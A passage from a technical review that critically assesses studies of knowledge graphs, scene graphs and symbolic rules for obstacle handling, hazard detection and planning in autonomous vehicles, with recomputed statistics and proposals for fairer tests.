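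*Knowledge Graphs as World Models for Material-Aware Obstacle Handling in Autonomous Vehicles* reports, in its abstract on the ICLR website, emergency stops in 13.3% more cases and a "6.6% higher success rate in lane-changing maneuvers". The first figure represents a difference of two objects and the second a difference of one. The study counted lane changes without scoring whether each was the right choice, so the second figure is not a success rate. Driving over the bag, which Bheemaiah and Yang consider correct, lowers the graph's count from nine lane changes to eight.

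### What the design can show

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the graph had no effect. It is about 0.48 for 2 against 0 emergency stops and 1.0 for 8 against 7 lane changes. A paired test, which takes into account that both drivers met the same objects, gives 0.5 and 1.0. For the paired test to fall below the usual 5% threshold, the graph would have had to change the outcome for at least six objects, all in the same direction:

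2 × 0.5⁶ = 0.03

Bheemaiah and Yang planned several trials per object but report a single outcome for each pairing, so the results don't show how much outcomes vary between runs.

They also typed in each object's name and dimensions instead of running a detector. This oracle perception skips the step the bag example depends on most. In the abstract, they credit the graph with "resolving conflicting sensor data", but it received no sensor data in this experiment.

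"Collide" and "stop" share one category, although they are opposite outcomes for an obstacle. The paper's text partly makes up for this for the blocked lane, where the autopilot drove straight on at all 15 objects and the car with the graph did so at 13, hitting objects that included the box, the cone and the shopping trolley. Under the bag-or-box rules, the car would have braked for the box, and the paper doesn't explain why the graph led to braking for a shopping cart but not for a trolley. For the free lane, the text doesn't separate collisions from stops, so the number of collisions that the graph prevented is unknown.

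The comparison driver was CARLA's autopilot, a weak stand-in for a current driving system. The autopilot belongs to the Traffic Manager, a module that runs the background traffic. According to CARLA's *Traffic manager* guide, background vehicles create obstacles and challenges for the vehicle that researchers are training or controlling.

Bheemaiah and Yang also make errors in their write-up. Their closing summary places the emergency stops where the lane was free and the lane changes where it was blocked, which is the reverse of what happened. They credit the graph with a lane change for "garbage 05", but in their table the object is the watering can. They describe the chair as having low elasticity and a low impulse when they explain the graph, but high elasticity and a strong impact when they explain why the car braked. Several references have placeholder author names, such as "A. Author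 and B. Researcher", so readers cannot trace those claims to a source.

### The gnome

The graph listed the gnome as a doll, with a low impact force and little risk to the wheels or underside, so the car drove on in the blocked lane. But the simulated gnome was hard and dense. It stayed in one piece, lodged under the car and pushed the car almost out of its lane.

The errors in earlier sections began with the detector, but here Bheemaiah and Yang typed in the correct name. The rules also worked as their author intended. The mistake was in the stored facts, so the collision would have happened even with a perfect detector. "Gnome" describes only a shape, and real gnomes may be concrete, ceramic or hollow plastic.

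The agreement among the graph's entries did not reveal the problem. Bheemaiah and Yang treat low density and high malleability as confirmation that a collision would be mild, and they connect properties that tend to occur together. But all these properties come from the object's name, so if someone has the wrong kind of gnome in mind, every entry can be wrong in the same direction. The tendencies also have exceptions, as they acknowledge. Lead, for example, is both very malleable and very dense.

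The cautious default from the previous section treats everything in the lane as an obstacle until the graph establishes that it is harmless. It would not have helped either, because the graph listed gnomes as soft and so wrongly classed this one as harmless. Under the penalties assumed in the bag example, the entry "soft" would have to be true of more than 99 gnomes in 100 before a car should rely on it. A planner that had no graph and avoided every object in its lane would have braked.

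Bheemaiah and Yang suspect that some CARLA objects differ from real ones in size, shape and properties. This could mean that the simulator was wrong and the graph right, but the same doubt applies equally to the study's success. If a simulated gnome can have the wrong hardness, so can a simulated bag, and driving over it shows little about real bags.

The gnome collision supports the case for inspection. An engineer investigating it can find the entry in the knowledge graph and correct it in a minute, which is not possible with a fact spread over the weights of a network. But the correction comes after the collision and applies only to gnomes.

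The graph also describes the impact but not what happens next. *CaSCo* (2026), a method for planning robot movements, lets a robot push or brush against objects when contact would do little harm. It uses a physics simulation to predict where each object ends up, including objects pushed by other objects. A similar planner for cars could in principle predict that a gnome would get stuck under the car. It would still need the gnome's true mass and hardness, and CaSCo is not a method for road driving.

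### Rules that shape a learner

Other simulator studies measure collisions more carefully but use simpler knowledge. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* (Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah, 2023) combines a shield with reinforcement learning on a three-lane highway. Rules in the logic language Prolog divide the space around the car into sections and mark each as busy or free. They allow a change to the left only if there is a left lane and its sections are free. The learner then chooses among the allowed actions. The other vehicles follow tracks from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways.

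During 1,500 training episodes, the learner with the rules never crashed or left the road, while the plain learner often did both. Sharifi and colleagues switched the shield off during testing to make the comparison fair, so the results reflect what the network had learned while training with the rules. Each agent drove 50 episodes in each direction.

| | Plain learner | Learner trained with rules |
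|---|---|---|
| Collisions, left to right | 14 | 2 |
| Left the road, left to right | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions, right to left | 5 | 3 |
| Left the road, right to left | 33 | 0 |

The difference of 14 to 2 is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.002 by Fisher's test). The difference of 5 to 3 could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.71), but it understates the plain learner's problems. If episodes ended at the first accident, as they did in training, 33 of the plain learner's 50 drives ended off the road before it could hit anyone. Five of the other 17 drives ended in a collision (29%), almost the same rate as in the other direction.

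These are real gains over a simple learner, but the conditions were favourable because both agents received exact positions from the recordings. The recorded vehicles do not react to the car and sometimes hit it from behind, and Sharifi and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to this. The rules use each vehicle's lane, position, dimensions and speed, but not its mass or stiffness. The experiment therefore supports simple rules about free space but does not test whether facts about materials help.

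Asodia, Sharifi and Fallah (2026) did not use exact positions in *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning*. In their CARLA scenario, a stationary vehicle hides part of a pedestrian crossing, and a pedestrian steps out as the car approaches. The car's only input is a camera image. A network sorts the pixels into classes, and a program turns the result into a symbolic code, a list of 2,048 numbers that represents each road user's class, place and neighbours. The learner controls throttle and brake. The table shows collisions in 100 episodes with 50 pedestrians, many of them running or crossing unexpectedly.

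| Input to the learner | Crossing partly hidden | Crossing fully hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Image features alone | 14 | 12 |
| Image features and symbolic code | 3 | 5 |
| Symbolic code alone | 30 | 33 |

The drop from 14 to 3 is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.009), but the drop from 12 to 5 might be (p ≈ 0.13). With fewer pedestrians, the two inputs that include image features differed by at most three collisions. Adding the code to the image features therefore helped in the hardest traffic, but the code alone was much worse than the image features.

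Asodia and colleagues also used logical rules during training to set how much the reward favours safety over speed. One of the safety rules applies when a vehicle hides the crossing, where a plain scene graph does not distinguish an empty crossing from a hidden one. Removing this rule and another about pedestrians on the crossing raised collisions to between 89 and 98%. When Asodia and colleagues also removed the two corresponding rules that favour speed, collisions were only 6 to 21%. Much of the increase therefore came from upsetting the balance between the safety and speed rules, and less from losing any particular piece of knowledge.

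Rules can also correct the detector's labels before the vehicle makes a decision. Kimbrell (2025), in *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, tested this on recordings from CARLA, using rules about traffic lights and about how vehicles behave near obstacles. The hybrid improved on the vision model by an amount that depended on how many images the rules applied to. No car acted on the corrected labels, so the test measured recognition and did not show whether the corrections improve avoidance. The idea might have helped with the gnome, because other cars steering round an object is evidence that it is solid, however the detector labels it.

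### Unfamiliar obstacles and learned drivers

A hybrid would add little if learned drivers already coped with unfamiliar obstacles. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested whether they do, using 100 pairs of CARLA routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic, but one contains something new, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Seven learned drivers drove every route with three random seeds. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate.

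On routes with unfamiliar obstacles in the lane, the four best driving models scored between 11 and 23. One of them, PlanT 2.0, scored only 12 even though it receives the true positions of all objects, so poor sensing cannot fully explain the low scores. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones from a construction site but left the large warning sign, PlanT's score fell from 100 to 0. It had apparently learned to steer around cones but not around obstacles in general.

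A rule-based driver that also receives true positions scored 94.6 over all the changed routes, against 64.8 for PlanT. This is strong simulator evidence for explicit rules, but the comparison is uneven because Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based driver to cover their new scenarios, while the benchmark's rules forbid training a learned driver on them. An object's position also determines the right action in these scenarios, so the result is not evidence for a graph of materials.

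Whether a knowledge layer could have prevented the learned drivers' failures depends on the type of failure. On one route, an obstacle was clearly visible in the LiDAR data of the learned driver TransFuser++, but its detector missed it, so a graph built from the detector's output would not have contained it either. On a fully blocked road, the same driver detected a vehicle and still planned to continue at full speed. There, a simple rule such as "stop for anything in your lane" would have been enough.

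The second kind of failure occurs in other models too. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) tests a driving model that reasons before it acts. The model's planned path ran into the hazard in 58% of CARLA scenes at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. Every scene has a twin without the obstacle, which shows that the obstacle caused the failure. In closed-loop tests, adding a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed drives raised the rate of front collisions from about one in four to about four in five.

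Several systems add an explicit layer around a trained driving model without changing the model. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), separate detectors build a second picture of the scene, and a rule-based program checks each planned path against it. If no path passes, a vision-language model picks a manoeuvre such as braking, going round the obstacle or reversing, and the program checks that too. On Fail2Drive, this improved all three driving models tested. Most of the gain came from avoided collisions, though in some of those cases the car stopped and could not continue. Part of the gain may come from better perception rather than the rules, since the system also adds detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles.

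*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines scene relations such as "obstacle passage" with driving skills, which are programs that coding agents revise between versions of the system. The team used Fail2Drive to develop the final version, so its gain there is not a test on unseen material. On Longest6, a held-out set of 36 routes, the driving scores of two unchanged models rose from 25 to 52 and from 22 to 47. Longest6 tests general driving, so these scores don't measure obstacle avoidance separately.

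Learned drivers are also improving without such layers. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) describes training a model further on situations it reached through its own driving, shortly before an expert had to take over. The trained model stops at fully blocked roads, where the earlier model SimLingo often collides, and its success rate on the changed Fail2Drive routes is about 8 points higher than SimLingo's. A hybrid that outperforms SimLingo may therefore still do worse than newer learned drivers.

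### What a fair test would need

The basic design is the one from the first section: the same vehicle, with and without the graph, in closed loop. The studies above show which further comparisons it needs, because "with a graph" can include other changes, such as AutoAgent0's extra detectors. Four versions of the vehicle would separate them:

| Version | What its result isolates |
|---|---|
| Strong learned driver alone | The level that a hybrid has to beat |
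| Same driver, plus a rule to avoid everything detected in the lane | The value of plain caution |
| Same driver, plus the knowledge graph | The value of stored facts, compared with the version above |
| As above, but with the true object names typed in | The loss caused by the detector |

The first three must use the same detector, including any new modules. Entering obstacle names or positions by hand makes the task much easier. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), an agent given the true coordinates of static obstacles on a simulated highway avoided all 28 without any stored facts about what they were.

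The test should also record how often the graph changes a decision, because otherwise readers could credit or blame it for results it did not affect. *Patronus* (Pal, 2026) describes a CARLA system in which rules check the choices of a large driving model. An audit of 36 episodes found that the system's veto never triggered, because an earlier program had already converted the model's requests into approved options. The car kept its lane, the default option, on 91% of time steps, and four episodes included a collision.

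The test objects must be new to the graph as well as to the network. Bheemaiah and Yang wrote facts for the same 15 kinds of object that they tested, so their experiment could not show how the graph handles an object nobody foresaw. Fail2Drive bans training on its test scenarios, and whoever writes the graph should not use them either. Someone else should weigh real objects, measure their stiffness and set the simulator to match. Otherwise the graph and the simulator may agree only because one person guessed the same values for both.

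Repeated runs are necessary because a good driver rarely collides. Suppose the learned driver hits 10% of the obstacles and the hybrid 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a study needs about 435 independent drives for each version. Thirty runs with each of 15 objects would reach that number but would mostly measure how much the simulator varies from run to run. To support a claim about unfamiliar objects in general, the drives should cover hundreds of different objects, and the researchers should train the learned parts several times, since results differ between training runs.

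Finally, the test has to measure how bad each contact is. A count of contacts would penalise the car that rightly drives over a bag. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines the probability of a collision with its severity, which it derives from the energy of the impact. That suits collisions between vehicles, but it would miss the gnome. If a 1,500 kg car at 13.9 m/s hits a 5 kg gnome and carries it along, the car loses only

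13.9 × 5 ÷ 1,505 = 0.05 m/s

The danger came from the change of direction after the contact, so the measure should include how far the car drifts sideways, whether the object stays under it, and how hard any braking is for the vehicles behind.

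## Tests on recorded sensor data: scene graphs, hazards and questions about the scene

In a simulator, a program's decisions can lead to a collision, but the sensor data are artificial and the objects may have the wrong properties. Recordings from real cars contain real glare, gaps and clutter in their images and laser points, but a program's decisions cannot change what happened next. Researchers therefore have programs answer questions about recorded scenes, rank the hazards in them or predict crashes, and compare the output with human labels. Researchers can also use recordings to measure how many facts in a graph are still right when they come from real detectors, since most of the simulator studies skipped detection.

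### How KLDrive builds and queries its graph

*KLDrive*, from March 2026, answers questions about nuScenes recordings, such as how many cars are in front of a standing pedestrian. It works in five steps:

1. Three detectors search the same moment for objects. One uses the cameras, one the LiDAR and one both.
2. A program pools their candidates. If two detectors report the same class at about the same position, size and heading, the program merges the reports and notes which detectors support the candidate.
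3. The program fills short gaps. If an object appears shortly before and shortly after the current frame but not in it, the program adds a candidate on the straight line between the two positions.
4. An energy function scores combinations of candidates, and the program keeps the combination with the lowest energy. These objects become the nodes of the scene graph.
5. A language model, Qwen3-7B, answers the question by choosing from a fixed set of operations on the graph. It receives the result of each operation before it chooses the next.

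Step 3 needs a frame from the future, so the method as published suits recordings and not a moving car.

The energy function decides which candidates are real. Let zᵢ be 1 if the program keeps candidate i and 0 if it drops it. The energy is

E = Σᵢ zᵢ (keepᵢ + motionᵢ + supportᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ zᵢ zⱼ pairᵢⱼ

The "keep" term is low for a confident candidate that several detectors support. The "motion" term is high if the candidate's status does not fit its speed, for example if a car labelled as parked moves at 8 m/s. The "support" term adds a penalty if neighbouring frames or surrounding detections offer little evidence for the candidate. The "pair" term adds a penalty if two candidates are probably the same object, and subtracts an amount if neighbouring frames show that they fit together.

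Suppose the pool contains a car whose own terms add up to −2 and, half a metre away, a second car with −1, and the penalty for a probable duplicate is 3. Keeping both gives −2 − 1 + 3 = 0, keeping only the second gives −1, and keeping only the first gives −2, the lowest total, so the program keeps the first. A simple confidence threshold might have kept both, making any count of cars in that scene one too high.

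To answer the question about the pedestrian, the language model selects the standing pedestrians, then the cars in front of the selected pedestrian, and then calls an operation that counts those cars. The count comes from the program, so it cannot include a car that the graph does not contain. The graph covers only the current scene, so the results show little about knowledge that holds from one scene to the next.

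### The price of imperfect perception

The main test uses 39,704 questions from NuScenes-QA, a benchmark built on nuScenes, with a fifth held out for testing. KLDrive answered 65.04% correctly, compared with 60.17% for the best of ten baselines, a driving-oriented language model called MAPLM. A second version of KLDrive used the human annotations instead of its own detections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column is the difference between the two versions.

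| Question type | MAPLM | KLDrive, detected facts | KLDrive, true facts | Loss from detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 79.29 | 74.67 | 88.55 | 13.88 |
| Counting | 18.45 | 64.46 | 78.92 | 14.46 |
| Object class | 60.67 | 54.30 | 80.11 | 25.81 |
| Motion status | 58.38 | 57.84 | 85.72 | 27.88 |
| Comparison | 70.55 | 53.23 | 82.01 | 28.78 |
| **All** | **60.17** | **65.04** | **84.49** | **19.45** |

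KLDrive leads MAPLM overall only because of counting questions, where it is 46 points ahead. MAPLM does better on the other four question types, by between half a point and 17 points. A program can count objects by adding up nodes, whereas a language model that produces the number directly has to keep track of every object at once.

Detection errors lower KLDrive's score by 19.45 points, four times its lead over MAPLM. The loss is largest for comparison questions, which depend on getting two objects right, as the earlier arithmetic on rules that need several facts predicts. Even with true facts, KLDrive falls 15.5 points short of a perfect score. In that setting it answered 85% of counting questions with a single condition correctly, but only 54% when the question also involved a relation between objects. The counting operation is exact, so most of these errors probably arise when the language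 model translates the question into operations.

Part of the detection loss comes from objects that no detector found. *KLDrive* reports what share of the annotated objects at least one detection covered:

| Source of detections | True objects covered |
|---|---|
| Camera detector | 40.98% |
| LiDAR detector | 40.18% |
| Camera and LiDAR fused | 77.01% |
| All three detectors pooled | 88.19% |

The energy function can only choose among candidates, so about one true object in eight is missing before it starts.

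The rest of the loss comes from wrong, duplicate or conflicting detections, which the energy function is trained to filter out. When the developers skipped this step and built the graph directly from the detectors' pooled output, accuracy was only 28.10%, and 12.5% on counting. Putting detections into a graph therefore gained nothing in itself, and the 37 points came from cleaning them first. A perception-driven system could place the same kind of filter in front of its planner, so this part of the gain is evidence for better perception more than for explicit reasoning.

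The fixed operations also matter. In another ablation, the same language model received the true graph as text and answered directly. The paper reports the result as 44.38% in its text but 53.50% in its table. The table is probably right, because the scores for the five question types average 53.8% and the text's figures for counting and comparison match the table. Using the table's figure, replacing free answers with fixed operations added 31 points.

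The baselines do not show what the graph adds to a given set of detectors. The developers connected each of KLDrive's three detectors to a trained answering network without a graph, and these systems scored 21 to 25%. But they answered fewer than 2% of the questions about an object's class correctly, while random guessing among ten classes would get about 10% right. The answering networks seem not to have learned those question types at all.

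In a second benchmark, GVQA, answers are whole sentences, and SPICE measures how well their content matches a reference answer. KLDrive scored 42.45, which the paper calls the best result, though its table lists 43.75 for LLaVA, a general model. Given the true facts, KLDrive still scored only 43.89, so the score depends little on whether the facts are right.

Processing time is the other barrier to on-road use. KLDrive took 1.26 s per question on a workstation and 57 s on a Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. At 50 km/h, a car travels 17.5 m in 1.26 s and almost 800 m in 57 s. The paper presents the system as a tool for offline analysis.

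#### A second measurement of the gap

Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets*, measured the same gap on a different task. They searched 850 recorded 15-second drives from the Argoverse 2 dataset for situations such as car-following and cut-ins. A rule defines each situation as a sequence of relations in successive scene graphs. In a cut-in, for example, another car drives in the lane to the right, partly enters the recording vehicle's lane, and is then directly ahead. The table shows F1 scores, from 0 to 1, for finding the right moment and the right car.

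| Source of the facts in the graph | Following within 30 m | Cut-in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images alone | 0.238 | 0.327 |
| Plus annotated positions and speeds | 0.423 | 0.813 |
| Plus a detailed map | 0.607 | 0.855 |

With camera images alone, the scene-graph program reported car-following in more than 90% of the drives that contained none. This result makes current perception look weaker than it is, because the program used a general object detector that was not trained specifically on road scenes. The program sometimes reported a pickup truck as both a car and a truck. It also assumed three lanes everywhere and estimated objects' positions from a fixed camera angle, so a bump in the road shifted all of them.

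The results in the lower rows overstate the method's performance, because Ramdhan and colleagues derived the reference answers from the same annotations and maps that they added to the graph. The score for following was still only 0.607, mainly because of tracking errors. If a car received a new identity halfway through, the graph contained two cars and neither satisfied the whole rule. When the scoring ignored which car the program had picked, the score rose to 0.802. A correct rule therefore needs consistent object identities as well as correct classes and positions.

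### Rules, a language model or both

In KLDrive, a language model handles every question. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) runs a rule-based program first and returns its answer if it finds exactly one in the scene graph. If the question is of an unsupported kind or several answers remain possible, a language model answers using the relevant part of the graph.

They tested this in September 2026 on 5,916 NuScenes-QA questions about ten nuScenes scenes, using graphs built from human annotations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with GPT-5.4-mini as the language model.

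| Question type | Rules alone | Language model alone | Rules first, then language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 76.22 | 84.33 | 88.80 |
| Counting | 51.40 | 65.45 | 75.65 |
| Object class | 43.21 | 61.77 | 69.88 |
| Motion status | 65.76 | 86.30 | 93.26 |
| Comparison | 65.57 | 76.21 | 74.08 |
| **All** | **61.43** | **75.15** | **80.63** |

The hybrid scored higher overall than both of its rivals, and its gain was similar with a second language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the score rose from 71.25% to 77.89%. The hybrid always passes comparison questions to the language model, so its 2-point deficit on them must come from variation between runs or from differences in retrieval. That deficit indicates how much of the gain could be noise, and the gains of 5.5 points overall and 10 points on counting are clearly larger.

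Rules alone did worst, although they worked on true facts and counted exactly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to varied wording and ambiguous references, which fixed rules cannot fully cover. They gave the rules-only version more rules than the hybrid has, so its score does not show how the hybrid would perform without its language model. For object classes, the rules returned no answer to 518 of 1,245 questions and were right on 74% of the others. They were more reliable for motion status, where they were right on 91% of the questions they answered. Much of the hybrid's advantage comes from using a rule only when it yields a single answer.

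This reverses the arrangement that Gilpin and Ilievski proposed, in which symbolic reasoning is used when a network is uncertain. Applying the rules first is useful because a program can check exactly whether its rules cover a question, while a network's confidence can be wrong. However, the program cannot check whether the graph matches the road. If two vans are ahead and the detector misses one, the graph contains a single van, and the program returns that van's status as the only possible answer. The test used true facts, which rule out this error, so it does not show whether the advantage would hold with real detections.

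Like the hybrid, the "language model alone" reads facts from the annotated graph rather than from the output of a perception system. The three-way comparison therefore supports using exact operations wherever a question allows them, once a graph exists, but it does not test whether a car should have a graph.

The hybrid took 15 s to answer each question and the language model alone took 22 s, including the wait for a remote server. The rules alone took negligible time, so a vehicle might use them at driving speed even if the language model is too slow.

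### Predicting crashes from scene graphs

Older work, mainly from the University of California, Irvine, used scene graphs to predict danger rather than to answer questions about the scene. *Scene-Graph Augmented Data-Driven Risk Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Decisions* (Yu, Malawade and colleagues, 2020) rated lane changes as risky or safe. Its program detected the objects in every frame of a short clip, estimated their positions on the ground, and linked them by relations such as "near" (within 16 feet, or 4.9 m) and "is in the left lane". One network then condensed each graph into a list of numbers, and another processed the sequence. The networks learned to assess risk from clips that people had rated, without any written rules about risk.

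On 1,043 simulated clips, this method reached 95.8%, against 91.4% for a network given images in which another program had highlighted the vehicles. With true positions from the simulator it reached 96.4%, so detection errors lowered its score by 0.6 points, compared with 19 in KLDrive. Simulated images are easier to interpret, and a misplaced car makes an exact count wrong but may not change a yes-or-no judgement about a whole clip.

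Yu and colleagues also trained both methods in simulation and tested them on 571 lane changes from real drives by Honda, where the graph method scored 87.8% and the baseline 70.3%. This looks like a strong result for explicit relations. But in the group's next paper, the same 571 clips contain 7.21 safe lane changes for every risky one. If the balance was the same in 2020, a program that always answered "safe" would have scored

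7.21 ÷ 8.21 = 87.8%

*Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction* (Malawade, Yu and colleagues, 2021) also used a fairer measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing or always giving the same answer and 1 for perfect predictions. After the move from simulated to Honda clips, the graph method scored 0.327 on average and a purely image-based network scored 0.060. The graph method had therefore learned something that carried over to real roads, but its predictions were still far from reliable.

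The harder test used real crashes from dashcam videos. Malawade and colleagues cut each video one second before the impact, labelled the earlier part "no collision" and the later part "collision", and obtained 657 clips. The graph method classified 70.07% correctly and the image-based network 48.90%. (The abstract gives an improvement of 29.47%, but the two accuracies differ by 21.17 points.)

Several features of this test favoured the graph method. The image-based network received greyscale pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels and did slightly worse than guessing. For the graph method, the researchers adjusted the estimate of ground positions by hand for each clip, which takes about a minute, too long for a moving car. The "collision" clips also include the crash itself, so a program could be right by recognising an accident already under way. The reported computing time of 0.48 ms per frame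 on an in-car computer leaves out detecting objects and building the graph, which probably take most of the time.

#### Video models without object graphs

The image-based network of 2021 was a weak baseline, and newer ones are much stronger. Graph methods also improved for a while. *STAGNet* (Vipulananthan, Mohottala and colleagues, 2025) combined graph networks with better video features and beat earlier methods on three crash datasets. A year later, *VAGNet* (Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, 2026), by two members of the same group, no longer represented individual objects. A large pretrained video network processes whole frames, and the only graph links one frame to the next. On four datasets, VAGNet predicted crashes with higher average precision than the earlier methods, including STAGNet, and needed less computation. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and summarises the share of alarms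 that are correct at different alarm thresholds.

In *BADAS*, Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues (2025) at the dashcam company Nexar also fine-tuned a pretrained video network on real collisions and near misses. On 1,344 of the company's clips, the network's average precision was 0.86 after training on 1,500 videos and 0.91 after training on 40,000. Two older research methods scored 0.48 and 0.53. A warning program that detects objects and lanes and applies distance rules scored 0.58, because it raised many false alarms in dense traffic.

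These figures are strong evidence for learning from video, but the largest test used Nexar's own data. On two datasets from other sources, the version trained on 1,500 videos only matched the distance rules. It ranked a random crash clip above a random harmless one 77% and 70% of the time, compared with 78% and 69% for the rules. Only the version trained on 40,000 videos beat the rules on both datasets. None of these studies includes the method by Malawade and colleagues, so the evidence against scene graphs is indirect. It concerns graphs of detected objects and their positions, not whether stored facts would help a video network.

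The newer papers also report problems with older test data. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that in three common datasets, 40 to 92% of the crashes do not involve the car with the camera. The share is 44% in the dataset that supplied the real crash clips for the 2021 test, so some of those predictions may have concerned accidents that did not involve the recording car. A system that brakes for every visible accident would often brake unnecessarily. In another dataset, according to Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, the crash videos are poor-quality YouTube clips and the normal drives are high-quality recordings. Many methods score above 99% on that dataset, probably because they recognise the difference in video quality.

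### Crash records as a knowledge graph

The graphs described so far contain only what detectors or annotators reported about the current scene. In *Hazard-Aware Traffic Scene Graph Generation*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2026) added background knowledge about real collisions, taken from crash investigators' files for the US road-safety agency NHTSA. The files cover 3,331 crashes and 5,935 vehicles, and record the weather, type of collision, objects struck, damage and injuries. The resulting knowledge graph has 16,066 nodes and 153,488 links.

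Crash records are a promising answer to the gnome problem because investigators have documented what happened when a vehicle hit a given kind of object, rather than leaving it to be guessed. But the records cover only encounters that ended in a crash, so they can show how severe a type of collision tends to be and not how often drivers pass the same object safely.

The system labels a single street image in three stages, without using a reasoner. One network outlines every object and surface, a second selects those that matter for the vehicle's path, and a third predicts how each could collide with the vehicle (for example head-on or by sideswipe), which side it is on, and how urgent it is. A separate program has converted the crash graph into vectors, and the third network receives the vector for the object's class and the vectors for damage and injury.

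Existing datasets have no labels of this kind, so Huang and colleagues labelled 820 images from Cityscapes, a dataset of urban street scenes. They compared their system with three general scene-graph methods (MOTIFS, VCTREE and PSGTR) and with CFHP, which ranks hazards.

| Measure | Hazard-aware system | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled relations among the 50 top predictions | 62.79% | 29.68% (MOTIFS) |
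| Finding the prominent hazards (F1, 0 to 100) | 90.89 | 72.51 (MOTIFS) |
| Ranking of hazards (mean average precision, top 10) | 82.90 | 60.97 (CFHP) |

The leads are large, but the same team defined the task, made the labels and designed a system to fit them, while the general scene-graph methods were developed for other tasks. The ablation should be more informative, because it removes only the crash data. Without the crash graph, the top urgency prediction was correct for 42.03% of objects, down from 80.10%.

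However, the share with the correct side fell almost as sharply, from 82.40% to 51.33%, although the part of the network that predicts the side never receives crash data. Removing the depth information instead gave 51.20%, and removing both gave 49.65%. If each kind of information contributed separately, removing both should lower the share much more than removing one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the parts reinforce one another. A simpler explanation that also fits is that the reduced versions trained poorly, in which case the ablation greatly overstates the value of the crash records.

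The system would not yet help with the bag-or-box decision, because it looks up crash knowledge through the 19 Cityscapes classes, which cover vehicles, people and parts of the street but not bags or boxes. The limit comes from these image labels rather than the crash files, which have 35 categories of struck object.

### Why a correct answer is not an avoided collision

All these tests score a label, a number or an alarm. Whether a system with a higher score would prevent more collisions depends on which errors remain, when its output arrives and what the planner does with it.

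A benchmark counts every wrong answer equally. KLDrive loses the same point for counting seven of eight parked cars as for missing a cyclist directly ahead, although the missing car may be far from the vehicle's path. Trucks and buses are among the classes that KLDrive confuses most, but a planner would brake for both. A correct answer can also hide a dangerous error. If the detector misses the nearer of two cars, the answer to "Is there a car ahead?" is still yes. Of the five question types, existence questions are the closest to obstacle detection, and KLDrive scored almost 5 points below MAPLM on them.

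Timing matters as much as correctness. Goldshmidt and colleagues asked ten people with training in defensive driving to mark the moment in each of 726 collisions when they would have started to react. The median was 1.70 s before the impact, and 90% of the marks fell between 0.70 and 3.47 s. Suppose the obstacle is stationary and the car drives at 50 km/h with a response time of 0.5 s. After a warning at 1.70 s, the car has 16.7 m left for braking and needs

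13.9² ÷ (2 × 16.7) = 5.8 m/s²

which is hard braking but possible on a dry road. After a warning at 0.70 s, it has 2.8 m left and cannot stop. Both warnings count as correct predictions.

Earlier warnings are not necessarily better either, since a program that sounds the alarm all the time would give the longest warning. The two older research methods in the same study gave their alarms an average of 9 to 10 s before the collision, long before anyone could have recognised the danger.

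Finally, the planner has to use the answer, and some learned drivers in the simulator tests did not. Tests on recorded data cannot detect this failure, because no car acts on the answer.

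## Planning benchmarks: rules, planner traces and retrieved knowledge

Planning benchmarks score a system's planned path or the resulting drive, so they can show whether a planner uses the knowledge it is given. Researchers have added explicit knowledge to planners as rules for choosing a manoeuvre, training data from rule-based planners, and text retrieved during the drive. Nearly all of these studies report a gain over a baseline. How much of that gain can be attributed to the knowledge depends on what else changed between the two versions and whether the test was large enough to rule out chance.

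### Rules that choose the manoeuvre

Wei and AbdAlmageed (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning*, extend MomAD, an end-to-end model that plans from camera images. Their system, NS-Plan, works in four steps:

1. A network detects objects in the camera images, and a program writes each one as a fact with its class, distance, speed, heading, position and time to collision.
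2. A language model, Qwen3, receives the facts and drafts three to six rules for that moment. Each rule suggests one of nine actions, such as "nudge left" or "emergency stop", and one of six speeds. If a rule contains an error, a program returns the error message and the model tries again.
3. Clingo, an answer set solver, combines these rules with a fixed set of safety rules and outputs one action and one speed. Emergency avoidance outranks precaution, and precaution outranks traffic law and efficiency.
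4. A planning network takes the decision as an extra input. A simple vehicle model turns the network's acceleration and steering into a path, to which the network adds small corrections.

In NS-Plan, the solver handles conflicts between traffic rules. This division of labour fits the driving-knowledge tests, in which GPT-5 pro correctly answered most questions about single rules but fewer than half of those about conflicting rules.

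However, the planned path may not follow the solver's decision. Training pushes the planning network to agree with the decision, but no program checks the finished path against it, so the network could receive "emergency stop" and still plan to drive on.

#### Results on nuScenes

The table shows the ablation on nuScenes, an open-loop test, with one training run per version.

| Version | Displacement error | Collision rate |
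|---|---|---|
| MomAD | 0.60 m | 0.09% |
| With the vehicle model | 0.58 m | 0.11% |
| With the rules | 0.49 m | 0.11% |
| With both (NS-Plan) | 0.48 m | 0.08% |

Over three runs, NS-Plan had an average planning error of 0.49 m and an average collision rate of 0.07%. SparseDrive, another model without rules, had a collision rate of 0.08%. The validation set has 6,019 samples, so a difference of 0.02 percentage points is about one colliding plan at each time step. This is too small a difference to show that NS-Plan collides less than MomAD, or that the rules alone make it collide more.

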